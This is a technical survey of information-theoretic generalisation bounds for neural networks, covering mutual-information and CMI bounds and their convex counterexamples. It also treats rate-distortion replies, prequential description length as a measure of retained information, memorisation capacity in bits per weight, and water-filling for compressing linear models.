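A compressor that sees only the weights cannot add information about the data. Let Ŵ be the compressed version of W. The pair (W, Ŵ) carries I(S;W) plus whatever Ŵ adds for someone who already knows W. Since Ŵ depends on the data only through W, it adds nothing. The pair also carries at least as much as Ŵ alone, so

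I(S;Ŵ) ≤ I(S;W).

The data-processing inequality applies to rounding, pruning by size and adding noise. It limits the compressed model's generalisation gap but not its empirical risk, which compression may raise. Yuheng Bu and colleagues later weighed these two effects against each other for linear regression.

The inequality can fail if the compressor uses the training data again. For example, Lotfi and colleagues kept training their MNIST network with rounding switched on, so the rounded weights may contain information that the unrounded ones lacked. In the extreme case, a compressor could discard the weights and store training labels instead. The entropy limit still holds, because it depends only on the size of the final file.

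When successive decisions use the same data, the information they carry about it adds up in a similar way. Xu and Raginsky bound the information in the final result by the sum of the information from each step, given the earlier steps. Choosing one of 720 combinations of settings therefore adds at most ln 720, or about 6.6 nats, to the information from training itself.

### Infinite information in continuous weights

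Suppose the data are n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the learner returns their mean w, and the loss on a number z is (w − z)². The expected gap is exactly 1/(6n), or less than three millionths for 60,000 numbers. But I(S;W) is infinite, because the data determine all of the mean's infinitely many digits, which were unpredictable beforehand. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the Xu–Raginsky bound is vacuous when a deterministic learner turns continuous data into continuous weights.

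Computers store each weight with finitely many digits, which limits the weights' entropy, but the limit is too high to help much. For 100,000 weights at 32 bits each, it still allows a gap of 4.3.

Coarser rounding does help, for example rounding the mean to one of 245 (about √n) evenly spaced values. The rounded mean has entropy of at most ln 245, or 5.5 nats, so its expected gap is at most 0.007. Rounding moves the mean by at most 0.002, which changes any loss by at most 0.004. This change can affect both the population risk and the empirical risk, so the expected gap of the unrounded mean is at most 0.015. This bound is far above the true value, but it is valid and informative even though the learner's own information term is infinite.

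Xu and Raginsky do the same for weights in a d-dimensional subspace with length at most B. Moving every weight vector to a grid point within 1/√n of it takes at most (2B√(dn))^d points, and the expected gap of the rounded weights is at most

√(2σ² d ln(2B√(dn))/n).

With d = 1,000, B = 1 and 60,000 examples, the bound is 0.28. The grid uses about 14 bits for each number, whereas Lotfi and colleagues used less than 3. Unlike the original bound, this one depends on the number of parameters, through d.

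Another remedy is to consider one example at a time. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) describes a bound by Bu and colleagues that averages √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)) over the examples Z_i. The mean of 60,000 numbers shares only about 1/(2n) nats of information with any one of them, so this bound is finite and gives 0.002.

### Guessing which examples the learner used

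In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a measure that is always finite. Their setup has a pool of 2n examples arranged in n pairs. A hidden coin toss decides which example in each pair goes into the training set, and the other is left for testing. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is how much the trained weights reveal about the tosses to someone who can see the whole pool. Since there are only n tosses, the CMI is at most n ln 2 nats. The pool is needed only for the proof and does not change how the model is trained.

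The bound follows from the same derivation, with the tosses in place of the data. If the weights were independent of the tosses, each pair would contribute the difference between two losses with a random sign. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ is 1 instead of 1/2. For a loss between 0 and 1, Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, state the result as

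E[gap] ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

CMI works well for models determined by a few training examples. Floyd and Warmuth's rectangle has real-valued sides, so I(S;W) can be infinite. But anyone who knows the pool of 2n examples can specify the rectangle by naming four of them, so its CMI is at most 4 ln(2n). For n = 60,000, this is 47 nats, and the expected gap is at most 0.04.

The conditional mutual information (CMI) bound is vacuous for the mean of n random numbers when the loss is between 0 and 1. Different selections from the pool almost always have different means, so an observer with the pool, the mean and enough computing power could recover every coin toss that selected the training data. The CMI is then n ln 2 and the bound is √(2 ln 2), or 1.18. For such a loss, the bound is non-vacuous only if the CMI is below n/2, although Lu and colleagues call CMI bounds "always non-vacuous".

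Weights can also contain information about the tosses that never affects a prediction. For example, a network could store a copy of its training set in weights that it multiplies by zero. Several later bounds therefore replace the weights with the model's predictions or losses on the pool. By the data processing inequality, neither replacement can increase the information. Lu and colleagues' own framework draws n training examples from a pool of n + m. With m = 1, the hidden choice is which example was left out, so the average is over n + 1 possibilities instead of 2^n. As m goes to infinity, the framework recovers the bound based on I(S;W).

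### Convex problems where the information stays large

The generalisation gap is small when the weights carry little information about the training data, but the converse is false. The clearest counterexamples come from stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is a convex function of the weights with bounded slope, and the weights must stay inside a ball. With suitable settings, gradient descent comes within order 1/√n of the lowest achievable population risk, regardless of the number of weights.

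In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) construct a problem of this type in which gradient descent reveals its training set. Each example has 1.5n² × 2^n coordinates, each a random bit. For n = 10, that is 153,600 coordinates, of which about 150 will be zero in all ten training examples. The loss makes gradient descent move the weights at those coordinates by a full step and keeps the others much closer to zero, so the weights show which coordinates are zero in every training example. Identifying each of these roughly 1.5n² coordinates takes about n bits, so I(S;W) is at least of order n³. The chance that an unused example also has zeros in all 150 places is about 2^(−150), so an observer with the pool can recover nearly every toss, and the CMI is of order n. Neither bound shrinks as n grows,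 although the true gap is at most of order 1/√n.

Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not fix the bounds. Noise in so many coordinates raises the population risk too much unless its variance is of order 2^(−n), and the marked coordinates are still easy to identify under noise that small. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem.

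This example concerns one algorithm and needs exponentially many weights. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) covers every algorithm with a much simpler problem. Each example z has d coordinates, which behave like tosses of d biased coins, and the loss is the squared distance between w and z. If a learner comes within ε < 1/54 of the lowest risk using n examples, then for some choice of biases I(S;W) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), ignoring logarithms. This is because an estimate of a coin's bias that beats a fixed guess must correlate with the observed tosses. The resulting information may be tiny for one coin, but it adds up over d coins. For learners with the optimal error of order 1/√n, the Xu–Raginsky bound is then at least of order √d/n^(9/4), which is useless once d is much larger than n^(9/2). The bound for one example at a time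 fails in the same way.

Livni's theorem still applies after rounding, because rounding an accurate learner's output to a fine grid gives another accurate learner. Adding noise either leaves the output with at least as much information as the theorem's lower bound or makes the learner inaccurate.

Livni left open whether CMI could give a better bound. Idan Attias and colleagues showed in 2024 that it cannot, using the loss −G⟨w, z⟩ with weights in a ball of radius R and examples of length at most 1. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) restates their result that, in sufficiently many dimensions, every learner accurate to within ε has some data distribution for which the CMI is of order (GR/ε)². An optimal learner needs the same order of examples, so the bound stays at order GR. The difficulty remains when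 the term (λ/2)‖w‖² is added to make the problem easier to learn. Attias and colleagues also describe an adversary that can identify a constant fraction of the training examples from the weights, while rarely mistaking other examples for training data.

### The reply from lossy descriptions

All these results concern the information in the exact weights, or in weights that remain accurate. Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, treat I(S;W) as the rate of a lossless description and ask what a lossy one would need. Their measure is a rate–distortion function: the smallest I(S;Ŵ) over all ways of producing a surrogate Ŵ such that

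E[gap of W] − E[gap of Ŵ] ≤ ε.

Applying the Xu–Raginsky bound to Ŵ and adding ε gives

E[gap of W] ≤ √(2σ² × rate/n) + ε.

The rounded mean was an example. A large I(S;W) is therefore no evidence of overfitting if a lossy description is short.

Because the distortion here compares gaps, it is easy to make a circular argument. A surrogate that ignores the data has a rate of zero and an expected gap of zero, so ε has to be the gap of W itself, and the bound shows only that this gap is no larger than itself. Haghifam and colleagues warn about this circularity. A lossy bound is informative only if one can limit ε without already knowing the gap of W.

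*Rate-Distortion Theoretic Bounds on Generalization Error for Distributed Learning* (Sefidgaran, Chor and Zaidi, 2022) gives a version for single runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(2σ²(R + ln(1/δ))/n) + ε, where R is the largest rate over all joint distributions of data and weights within a KL divergence of ln(1/δ) from the real one. If a learner memorises its training data in one run in ten, conditioning on those runs gives a distribution at a divergence of ln 10. For δ = 0.05 the limit is ln 20, so R includes the full rate of memorisation. The bound does not divide by δ, but the learner has to be compressible under every distribution within the limit.

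Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi combine lossy description with CMI. Before seeing the data, they draw a random matrix Θ with D rows and d columns. They reduce the D weights to the d numbers ΘᵀW, then add noise to these numbers or round them to get Ŵ. The surrogate model is ΘŴ. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* had already used random projection in this way in bounds based on I(S;W).

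For the loss −G⟨w, z⟩, random projection to one dimension is enough. The gap of w equals G times the inner product of w with the difference between the sample mean and the true mean. That difference has length at most about 1/√n. Random projection preserves inner products up to an error comparable to the product of the two lengths, so even a single random direction gives an error of order GR/√n. The projection is a single number, which carries little information whatever the original dimension. The table lists the results of the lossy bounds on each counterexample.

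| Counterexample | Learners affected | Standard bound | Lossy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent with particular settings | Does not shrink with n | Order 1/n |
| Livni, squared distance | Every accurate learner | Grows with the dimension | Order 1/√n |
| Attias and colleagues, linear loss | Every accurate learner | Does not shrink with n | 8GR/√n |
| Attias and colleagues, linear loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖² | Every accurate learner | Does not shrink with n | 8GR/√n |

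The 2025 paper credits the figure in the first row to the appendix of *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (2023). The other three rows are essentially one result. The squared length of w contributes equally to population risk and empirical risk, so it cancels from the gap and leaves the linear loss. The reply in the last row is also only partly successful. An optimal learner there reaches an error of ε with about 1/ε examples, but the lossy bound at that sample size is of order √ε.

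These gaps were already easy to bound by other means. For the linear loss, the gap is at most GR times the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, and that distance is at most 1/√n on average. This two-line argument gives a bound of GR/√n for every algorithm, eight times tighter than the lossy bound. Livni makes a similar point about his own example. The reply therefore shows that information-theoretic bounds can be repaired for these problems, but it doesn't improve on what was already known about them.

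It also does not contradict the lower bounds of Livni and Attias, because those bounds do not cover learners like the surrogate. The squared length of ΘŴ grows roughly as D/d, so ΘŴ lies far outside the ball. With a squared-distance loss, the surrogate's training and population risks are both very large, and only the difference between them resembles that of the original. For the linear loss, Sefidgaran and colleagues construct a surrogate of this type, with d of order ln n, and show that its average gap is almost the same as the original's and that no adversary can reliably pick out training examples from it. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. The result of Attias and colleagues still implies that an accurate learner must memorise if its weights have to stay in the ball.

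Sefidgaran and colleagues extend the method to a wider family of problems in which the loss depends on the weights through an inner product and need not be convex. The bound for these problems shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/4). Whether it extends to more general settings is an open question.

### Lower bounds from finite-length coding

Upper bounds on the gap cannot show how many examples a task requires. Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, address this with a different analogy, treating the task as the object being compressed and the training set as its description. Sampling acts as the encoder and the learning algorithm as the decoder. The weights are the decoder's output, so their size does not matter.

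The analogy with rate-distortion theory becomes exact if we divide the input space into regions. k regions are selected at random, a sampling strategy collects n examples from them, and the algorithm returns a model. The distortion is the model's error on the selected regions. If each example takes b bits, the rate is bn/k, so the lowest rate for a given distortion determines the size of the smallest sufficient training set.

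Classical rate–distortion theory describes the limit of infinitely long messages. Finite-blocklength theory adds a correction for messages of length k. To keep the distortion below d except with probability ε, the lowest rate is about

R(d) + √(V(d)/k) Q⁻¹(ε),

where R(d) is the classical limit, V(d) measures how much the required description length varies between messages, and Q⁻¹(0.05) is 1.64. With 100 symbols the correction is 0.16√V(d), and with 10,000 it is a tenth of that.

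Sugiyama and Uchida adapt the part of this theory that proves limits on what any code can achieve. For any fixed learning algorithm, they derive lower bounds on the number of examples and on the error. These bounds hold even with the best possible sampling strategy for that algorithm, so they also cover active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to label. One term in the bounds measures how strongly the algorithm overfits, and they relate it to the mutual information in the upper bounds. Another measures how poorly the algorithm's built-in preferences suit the task.

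The error in these bounds is the loss on new data, not the generalisation gap, and for finite k it covers only the selected regions. The theory assumes that the error is bounded, that learning the regions together takes no more data than learning them separately, and that some sampling strategy meets the error target exactly with the least possible information.

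## Estimating retained information from the training run

The size of a compressed network depends partly on how good the compression method is. The training run gives a second estimate of how much information the network has retained, without compressing the weights. An untrained network predicts its first examples badly, and its loss falls as it learns. The estimate is based on how far the loss falls and how long that takes.

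### Sending the labels while training

The estimate uses a prequential ("predictive sequential") code, an idea that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. As in the two-part code, Alice has the labels of a training set and Bob has only the inputs. They agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, so the same data always gives both of them exactly the same network. Then they work through the labels in blocks:

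1. Alice sends the first block in a uniform code, because an untrained network has nothing useful to predict.
2. Alice and Bob each train a network on all the labels that Bob has so far.
3. Alice encodes the next block using her network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Bob can decode it because his network makes the same predictions.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label, and then train once more on the whole set.

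Bob now has Alice's final network, although she never sent him a weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 labels in ten equally common classes, and the final network's loss on them is 0.1 bits per label.

| Labels | Bits per label when sent | Bits sent | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 3.32 | 3,322 | 3,222 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
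| 4,001 to 10,000 | 0.4 | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Total | | 8,822 | 7,822 |

A uniform code would have taken 33,219 bits. If Bob had started with the final network, Alice could have sent the labels in 1,000 bits. The prequential code took 8,822 bits, and the difference of 7,822 bits is the prequential regret. On a plot of loss against the number of labels sent, the regret is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Since starting with the network would have saved this many bits, it is natural to read the regret as the amount of information in the network.

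In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied the code to deep networks and proposed this interpretation of the regret. They compared how many bits different codes use to encode the training labels, including the bits used to describe the model.

| Code | MNIST (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
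| Noisy weights, with bits-back | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks behind the prequential figures reach test accuracies of 99.5% and 93.3%. The prequential code is weak at the start, when a large network overfits the first few blocks. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network predicted new labels better than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but its total code length only caught up after 5,000. Switching between networks that stopped training at different times shortens the code. The code length therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the final network.

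A large network can eventually memorise random labels, but it predicts the labels in each new block no better than chance. With ten classes, its regret is therefore about 3.32 bits per label, which is all the information the labels contain.

The 4,100 bits for MNIST cannot be used in the code-length bound to limit the gap to 15 percentage points. Bob needs the training images to rebuild the network, so the code depends on the sample. With a code of this kind, the proof covers only fresh labels for the same images, and a clear picture of a 7 would be labelled 7 again.

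Language models avoid this problem because the code sends the text itself, so Bob needs no separate inputs. This code is a valid description of the final model, but a very long one. It takes at least 2 nats per token, roughly the loss of a good model, and the token-level bound multiplies this by the loss of uniform guessing, about 11 nats. To get a useful number, one has to subtract the nats needed to encode the text from the total.

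### Subtracting the cost of the data

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, whose main bound uses 4-bit weights, also makes this subtraction. Finzi and colleagues start from an identity for Kolmogorov complexity K. For a data set X and a model h, and up to a small constant,

K(h) = K(X, h) − K(X | h).

The information in the model is the code length needed to describe the data and model together, minus the code length needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. Replacing the first term with the prequential code length and the second with the code length of the data under the final model gives the regret.

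For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues fit the regret as 6 × 10⁵ · N^0.5 bits, where N is the number of weights and the exponent is uncertain by ±0.1. Quadrupling both the model and its data would therefore only double the information. Scaling laws predict a similar exponent. If the loss approaches its limit as D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens, the area between the loss curve and the final loss grows as D^(1−β). Published fits give β = 0.37, so the predicted exponent is 0.63.

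| Weights | Estimate (bits per weight) | 4-bit rounding (bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 72 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 19 | 4 |
| 12 billion | 5.5 | 4 |
| 22.5 billion | 4 | 4 |

At every size Finzi and colleagues tested, the estimate is above the simple count of 4 bits per weight and gives looser bounds. They extrapolate that the two curves cross at about 20 billion weights in one passage and 30 billion in another. The extrapolation is fragile. If the estimate's curve keeps its value at one billion weights, changing its exponent by 0.1 in either direction puts the crossing anywhere from 13 to 49 billion. The more robust finding is that retained information grows more slowly than data, so the complexity per token should fall with scale. They acknowledge that this takes the shape of the loss curve as given and does not explain why models learn at that rate.

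For the smallest model, the regret is 72 bits per weight, more than twice the 32 bits per weight of the raw file, so the regret can greatly overstate the information in a model. It can also understate that information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that both code lengths are only upper limits on the Kolmogorov complexities they replace, and the difference between two upper limits is not an upper limit on the difference. Consider again a network that stores a copy of its training set in weights that it multiplies by zero. The copy does not affect the predictions, so it leaves the regret unchanged. But anyone with the weights can read the data from them, so K(X | h) is almost zero and K(h) is as large as the data set. Finzi and colleagues concede that the term they subtract is "not a strict lower bound", yet they write the result as an upper bound on K(h).

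*From Entropy to Epiplexity* raises a second objection. Even if a description of that length exists, turning it back into a model might take far longer than training did. This is a problem for the paper, which aims to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, but not for a generalisation bound.

The area between the loss curve and the final loss gives sensible results as a rough measure of retained information. It is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for simple data, where the loss falls at once and then stays flat. The paper illustrates this with cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule. Language models learn almost nothing from a chaotic rule and quickly master a periodic one. When a rule has complex but partly predictable behaviour, their loss keeps falling for a long time, and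 the measured information is much higher.

The requential code of Qiu and colleagues replaces the subtraction with an explicit description of a student model. It is also shorter, because at each step it counts only the distance between the student and a teacher slightly ahead of it. The regret counts the whole distance between the current model and the final one, although a single step of training covers only a little of that distance. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the prequential estimate is typically several times larger, but the two usually rank data sets in a similar order.

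Calculating the requential length takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Using this length, Qiu and colleagues find that larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller models with the same loss, a pattern that counting bits per weight could never reveal.

### Regret and the generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues ask what the regret provably bounds. Their theorem assumes weights of finite precision and a regret that is never negative. If training is deterministic, then

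expected regret ≥ H(W | inputs) + expected KL divergence from the true label distribution to the prequential predictions.

H(W | inputs) is the entropy of the trained weights for someone who knows the training inputs but not their labels. If training is random, we can use a bits-back argument to replace this entropy with the mutual information between the weights and labels, given the inputs.

The theorem also requires a condition that the paper calls interpolation-genericity. The network must give the actual training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who knows the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights. Yang and colleagues argue that this holds when the network nearly fits its labels and many different labellings would have led to the same weights. It fails when the network underfits or memorises. They cannot check the condition directly for a real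 network.

The condition probably fails for most real networks. Changing one label out of 50,000 will usually change the weights, if only in their last digits. An ideal observer could then identify the labels with certainty, and the condition would require a training loss of exactly zero.

The theorem is nearly as useful without the condition. The weights cannot contain more information about the labels than the labels' entropy, and no code can average fewer bits than that entropy. So the expected prequential code length, with nothing subtracted, is always an upper bound on this information. For a network that nearly fits its labels, this bound differs little from the regret.

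This argument also shows that the theorem guarantees little. Clear photographs nearly determine their labels, so the entropy of the labels given the images is close to zero. H(W | inputs) is then close to zero too, even for a lookup table that fails on every new image.

Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test error. They randomly split a fixed pool of m + n labelled examples into m for training and n for testing. Because their code for the weights depends on the training inputs, the description must also identify the split. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, identifying it takes about 39,000 bits. The bound also multiplies the expected regret by 2/δ, which is 40 at 95% confidence.

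The bound is vacuous, even with a regret of zero, because the description has to identify the split. The theorem can exclude an outcome only if its probability under a random split is below the description's share of δ, which is less than one divided by the number of possible splits. If a network is wrong on every test example, the chance that a random split would fill the test set with its errors is at least one divided by the number of splits, so the theorem never excludes a test error of 100%. The version for random training has the same defect. Yang and colleagues describe the extension from a fixed test set to population risk as an open problem, but that would first require a way to handle the split that loosens the bound less.

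The evidence for using the regret therefore comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on 15,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10. They varied the depth (56, 83 or 110 layers), the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the batch size, the random seed and the subset. Among the networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret per image had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether measured in log loss or error rate. An earlier attempt to estimate I(S;W) on the same grid of settings gave correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08.

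For CIFAR-100, they trained 99 residual networks on all 50,000 images, varying the architecture, weight decay and dropout rate (how often training randomly switches units off) one at a time. The correlations were again above 0.9. Three networks had a negative regret, although a description length cannot be negative. All three had strong weight decay and fitted less than a quarter of their training images.

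A correlation of 0.92 sounds like strong evidence that compression explains generalisation, but part of it is arithmetic. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a close relative of the regret. They subtract the final model's loss on test data instead of its loss on the training data. It follows that

regret per example = excess description length per example + (test loss − training loss).

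The term in brackets is the generalisation gap in log loss, which the regret is supposed to predict. If the excess description length were the same for every network, the correlation would be 1, whatever caused the gap.

Yang and colleagues correctly say that the regret can be computed from the training set alone, but it also includes a good deal of held-out testing, because every image after the first block contributes the loss of a network that has not yet trained on it. The prequential code length is therefore an average of validation losses from different stages of training. A more informative experiment would compare the regret with the loss on the last block alone.

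These correlations also cover only the settings that the experiments varied. All the networks are residual networks for small photographs, and neither the number of training images nor the amount of label noise varied within a data set. The regret may still be a convenient warning sign of overfitting, especially when there is no separate test set.

### Compressed weights and compressed representations

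"Compression" has another meaning in this literature besides a short description of the weights. In work on the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, a network's internal representation of an input (the activations of one of its layers) is compressed if it retains little information about the input.

A network's representation can retain little information even when its weights retain a lot, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the first layers are a lookup table that recognises each training photograph and passes on only the label. With ten classes, the representation contains at most about 3.3 bits per photograph, while the weights contain the whole training set. Conversely, a layer that copies its input has a very short description, but its representation retains everything about the input.

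The lookup table shows why a compressed representation does not by itself prevent overfitting. The original theory assumes an encoder (the part of the network that computes the representation) that does not depend on the data. Yang and colleagues separate the two kinds of compression for an encoder that does:

I(inputs; representations) ≤ I(inputs; representations | encoder) + I(inputs; encoder).

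The first term on the right measures how much the representations reveal to someone who knows the encoder. The second measures how much the encoder reveals about the training inputs, and is at most the expected code length of the weights. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues had already added a similar term to the theory in 2023 to prove a generalisation bound.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a network with a short description is also compressed in the sense of the corrected theory, but a short description limits only the second term, as the copying layer shows. On CIFAR-10, the smallest estimate of representation information across layers correlated with the loss gap at 0.71, and adding an estimate for the weights raised the correlation to 0.84.

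### What the bits in a weight are for

Several different numbers go by the name of "bits per weight".

| Quantity | Bits per weight |
|---|---|
| Storage in the usual 16-bit format | 16 |
| Size after lossless compression, Llama-3 | about 10.5 |
| Random text that a small language model can memorise | about 3.6 |
| Facts that a language model can store | about 2 |
| Random labels that a small transformer can memorise | about 0.8 |

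The second figure comes from *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026). The 16-bit format that Llama-3 uses has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the remaining digits. Most weights are similar in size, so their exponents are predictable, and a lossless compressor can shrink the file by about a third. The remaining digits look random, but they need not hold anything the model has learned, since rounding removes most of them with little effect on accuracy.

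*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures how much data a model's weights can hold. The researchers trained small GPT-style models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. The number of bits memorised is the total content of the strings minus their code length under the trained model. As the data set grows, this number rises and then levels off. For a model with 6.9 million weights, it levels off at about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings.

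Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the extra bits hold very little information. These figures are lower limits, because a model trained with a better method might store more.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information models store by training them on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it occurred 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits preserved the 2-bit capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were irrelevant text, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much as models trained without that text.

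The lowest figure, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), is for small transformers that memorise random labels. Lifar and colleagues call the memorisation studies inconclusive because their estimates differ, but experiments with different tasks and training procedures would be expected to disagree somewhat. None of these capacities is the code length of a particular trained model, so they cannot be used as one in a generalisation bound.

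Capacity also differs from the amount of information a model holds about its particular training sample. Morris and colleagues measure this amount by comparing the trained model with a reference model that has learned from much more text. If the trained model encodes a training passage in fewer bits than the reference model does, they count the difference as unintended memorisation. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power 100?" may have memorised the answer or calculated it, and the comparison is meant to distinguish the two.

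On real text, unintended memorisation increased with model size and decreased with training set size. When the training set was large enough and contained no duplicates, a model given the first 32 tokens of a passage completed training passages correctly no more often than new ones.

Most of what such a model has learned also applies to new text. English spelling takes up bits in the weights, but spelling is the same in new documents, so those bits do not contribute to a generalisation gap. In the example with 10,000 labels, suppose the final network's loss is 0.1 bits per label in training and 0.3 on test data. This gap of 0.2 bits per label accounts for 2,000 of the 7,822 bits of regret. The other 5,822 are excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues interpret as information that carries over to new data. They argue that excess description length is about zero for random labels,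 which leaves only memorisation.

A code fixed before training contains no English, so the code length of the trained model must include the bits that describe spelling. I(S;W) excludes those bits because the model would have learned the same spelling from any large sample of English. This difference is one reason code-length bounds are so loose for language models. According to the fit for Pythia, a model with a billion weights retains about 19 billion bits, or almost one bit for each of its 20 billion training tokens. Using that figure as the complexity in the token-level bound would allow a gap of more than 7 nats per token. Yet a model trained on each token only once does about as well on new text as on its training text, so nearly all of those bits must describe the language rather than the particular sample.

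## How few bits can describe a linear model

If models come from a known distribution, rate–distortion theory sets a lower limit on the average size of a compressed model. For linear models, this limit has an exact formula, which also shows how to divide the bits among the weights.

### The cost of a Gaussian weight

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = wᵀx = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n. Here n is the number of weights, not the number of training examples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, ask how few bits can describe w if the compressed weights ŵ may change the output slightly. They assume that the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with variance λ_i for input i. The distortion is the expected squared change in the output. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish:

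E[(wᵀx − ŵᵀx)²] = Σ λ_i (w_i − ŵ_i)².

An error in a weight therefore matters in proportion to the variance of its input.

The theory also treats the weights as random. Suppose they are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances σ_i². The rate is the mutual information between the original and compressed weights, and R(D) is the rate–distortion function.

Let D_i be the mean squared error that compression leaves in weight i. A Gaussian with variance v has a differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous quantities) of ½ log₂(2πev), and no other distribution with the same variance has more. Someone who knows only the compressed weight therefore has a remaining uncertainty of at most ½ log₂(2πeD_i) about the original. The uncertainty was ½ log₂(2πeσ_i²) at the start, so the description must supply the difference, which is at least

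½ log₂(σ_i²/D_i) bits.

Each extra bit divides the squared error by four. An error of σ_i² takes no bits, because the receiver can set the weight to zero. For independent weights, the total rate is at least the sum of these terms.

### Weighted water-filling

It remains to choose the errors D_i so that the sum is as small as possible while the total distortion, Σ λ_iD_i, stays at D. Weight i contributes λ_iD_i to the distortion. Letting this contribution grow slightly saves bits in inverse proportion to its current size. If two weights contribute different amounts, we can therefore save bits by moving some distortion from the larger contributor to the smaller one. At the optimum all contributions equal the same number μ, except that no weight needs to contribute more than λ_iσ_i², the distortion from dropping it altogether. This gives

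D_i = min(μ/λ_i, σ_i²),

with μ chosen so that the contributions add up to D.

Gao and colleagues call this weighted water-filling. Each weight is represented by a tank whose width is the variance of its input and whose height is the variance of the weight. Every tank receives the same volume of water, μ, or as much as it can hold. The depth of the water is the error D_i, which rises faster in narrower tanks, and a weight whose tank is full gets no bits. In their example, three weights and their inputs both have variances 3, 2 and 1, so the tanks hold 9, 4 and 1 units. The third tank is full when the total distortion reaches 3, the second when it reaches 9, and the first at 14. The rates at these points are 2.58, 0.58 and 0 bits.

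So far the formula is only a lower limit. To reach it, a compressor has to leave an error that is Gaussian and independent of the compressed weight, since then every inequality in the argument becomes an equality. With Gaussian weights this is possible. The compressor multiplies w_i by 1 − D_i/σ_i² and adds Gaussian noise with variance D_i(1 − D_i/σ_i²). For a weight of variance 1 and a target error of 0.8, it keeps a fifth of the weight and adds noise of variance 0.16. The squared error is then 0.64 from the shrinking plus 0.16 from the noise. (The algorithm box in the paper has the cases for kept and dropped weights the wrong way round, but the text beside it is correct.)

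This recipe gives the right mutual information but does not yet produce a string of bits. To produce one, the sender and receiver share a long list of random candidates drawn from the distribution of the compressed weights, and the sender transmits the position of a candidate close to the real weights. If they compress k models together at R(D) bits each, a list of slightly more than 2^(kR(D)) candidates is enough when k is large.

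Gao and colleagues state that the limit also holds and can be achieved for correlated weights, but the formula cannot be exact in that case, because it gives −1.2 bits at the largest distortion for two weights of variance 1 with a correlation of 0.9.

### Two weights

If two weights each have variance 1 and their inputs have variances 4 and 0.25, the output of the original model has a variance of 4.25. The table compares the optimum with a compressor that leaves the same error in both weights.

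| Total distortion | Allocation | Error in weight 1 | Error in weight 2 | Bits for weight 1 | Bits for weight 2 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Optimal | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.16 | 0.16 | 2.32 |
| 0.4 | Equal precision | 0.094 | 0.094 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 3.41 |
| 0.6 | Optimal | 0.0875 | 1 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 0.6 | Equal precision | 0.141 | 0.141 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.82 |

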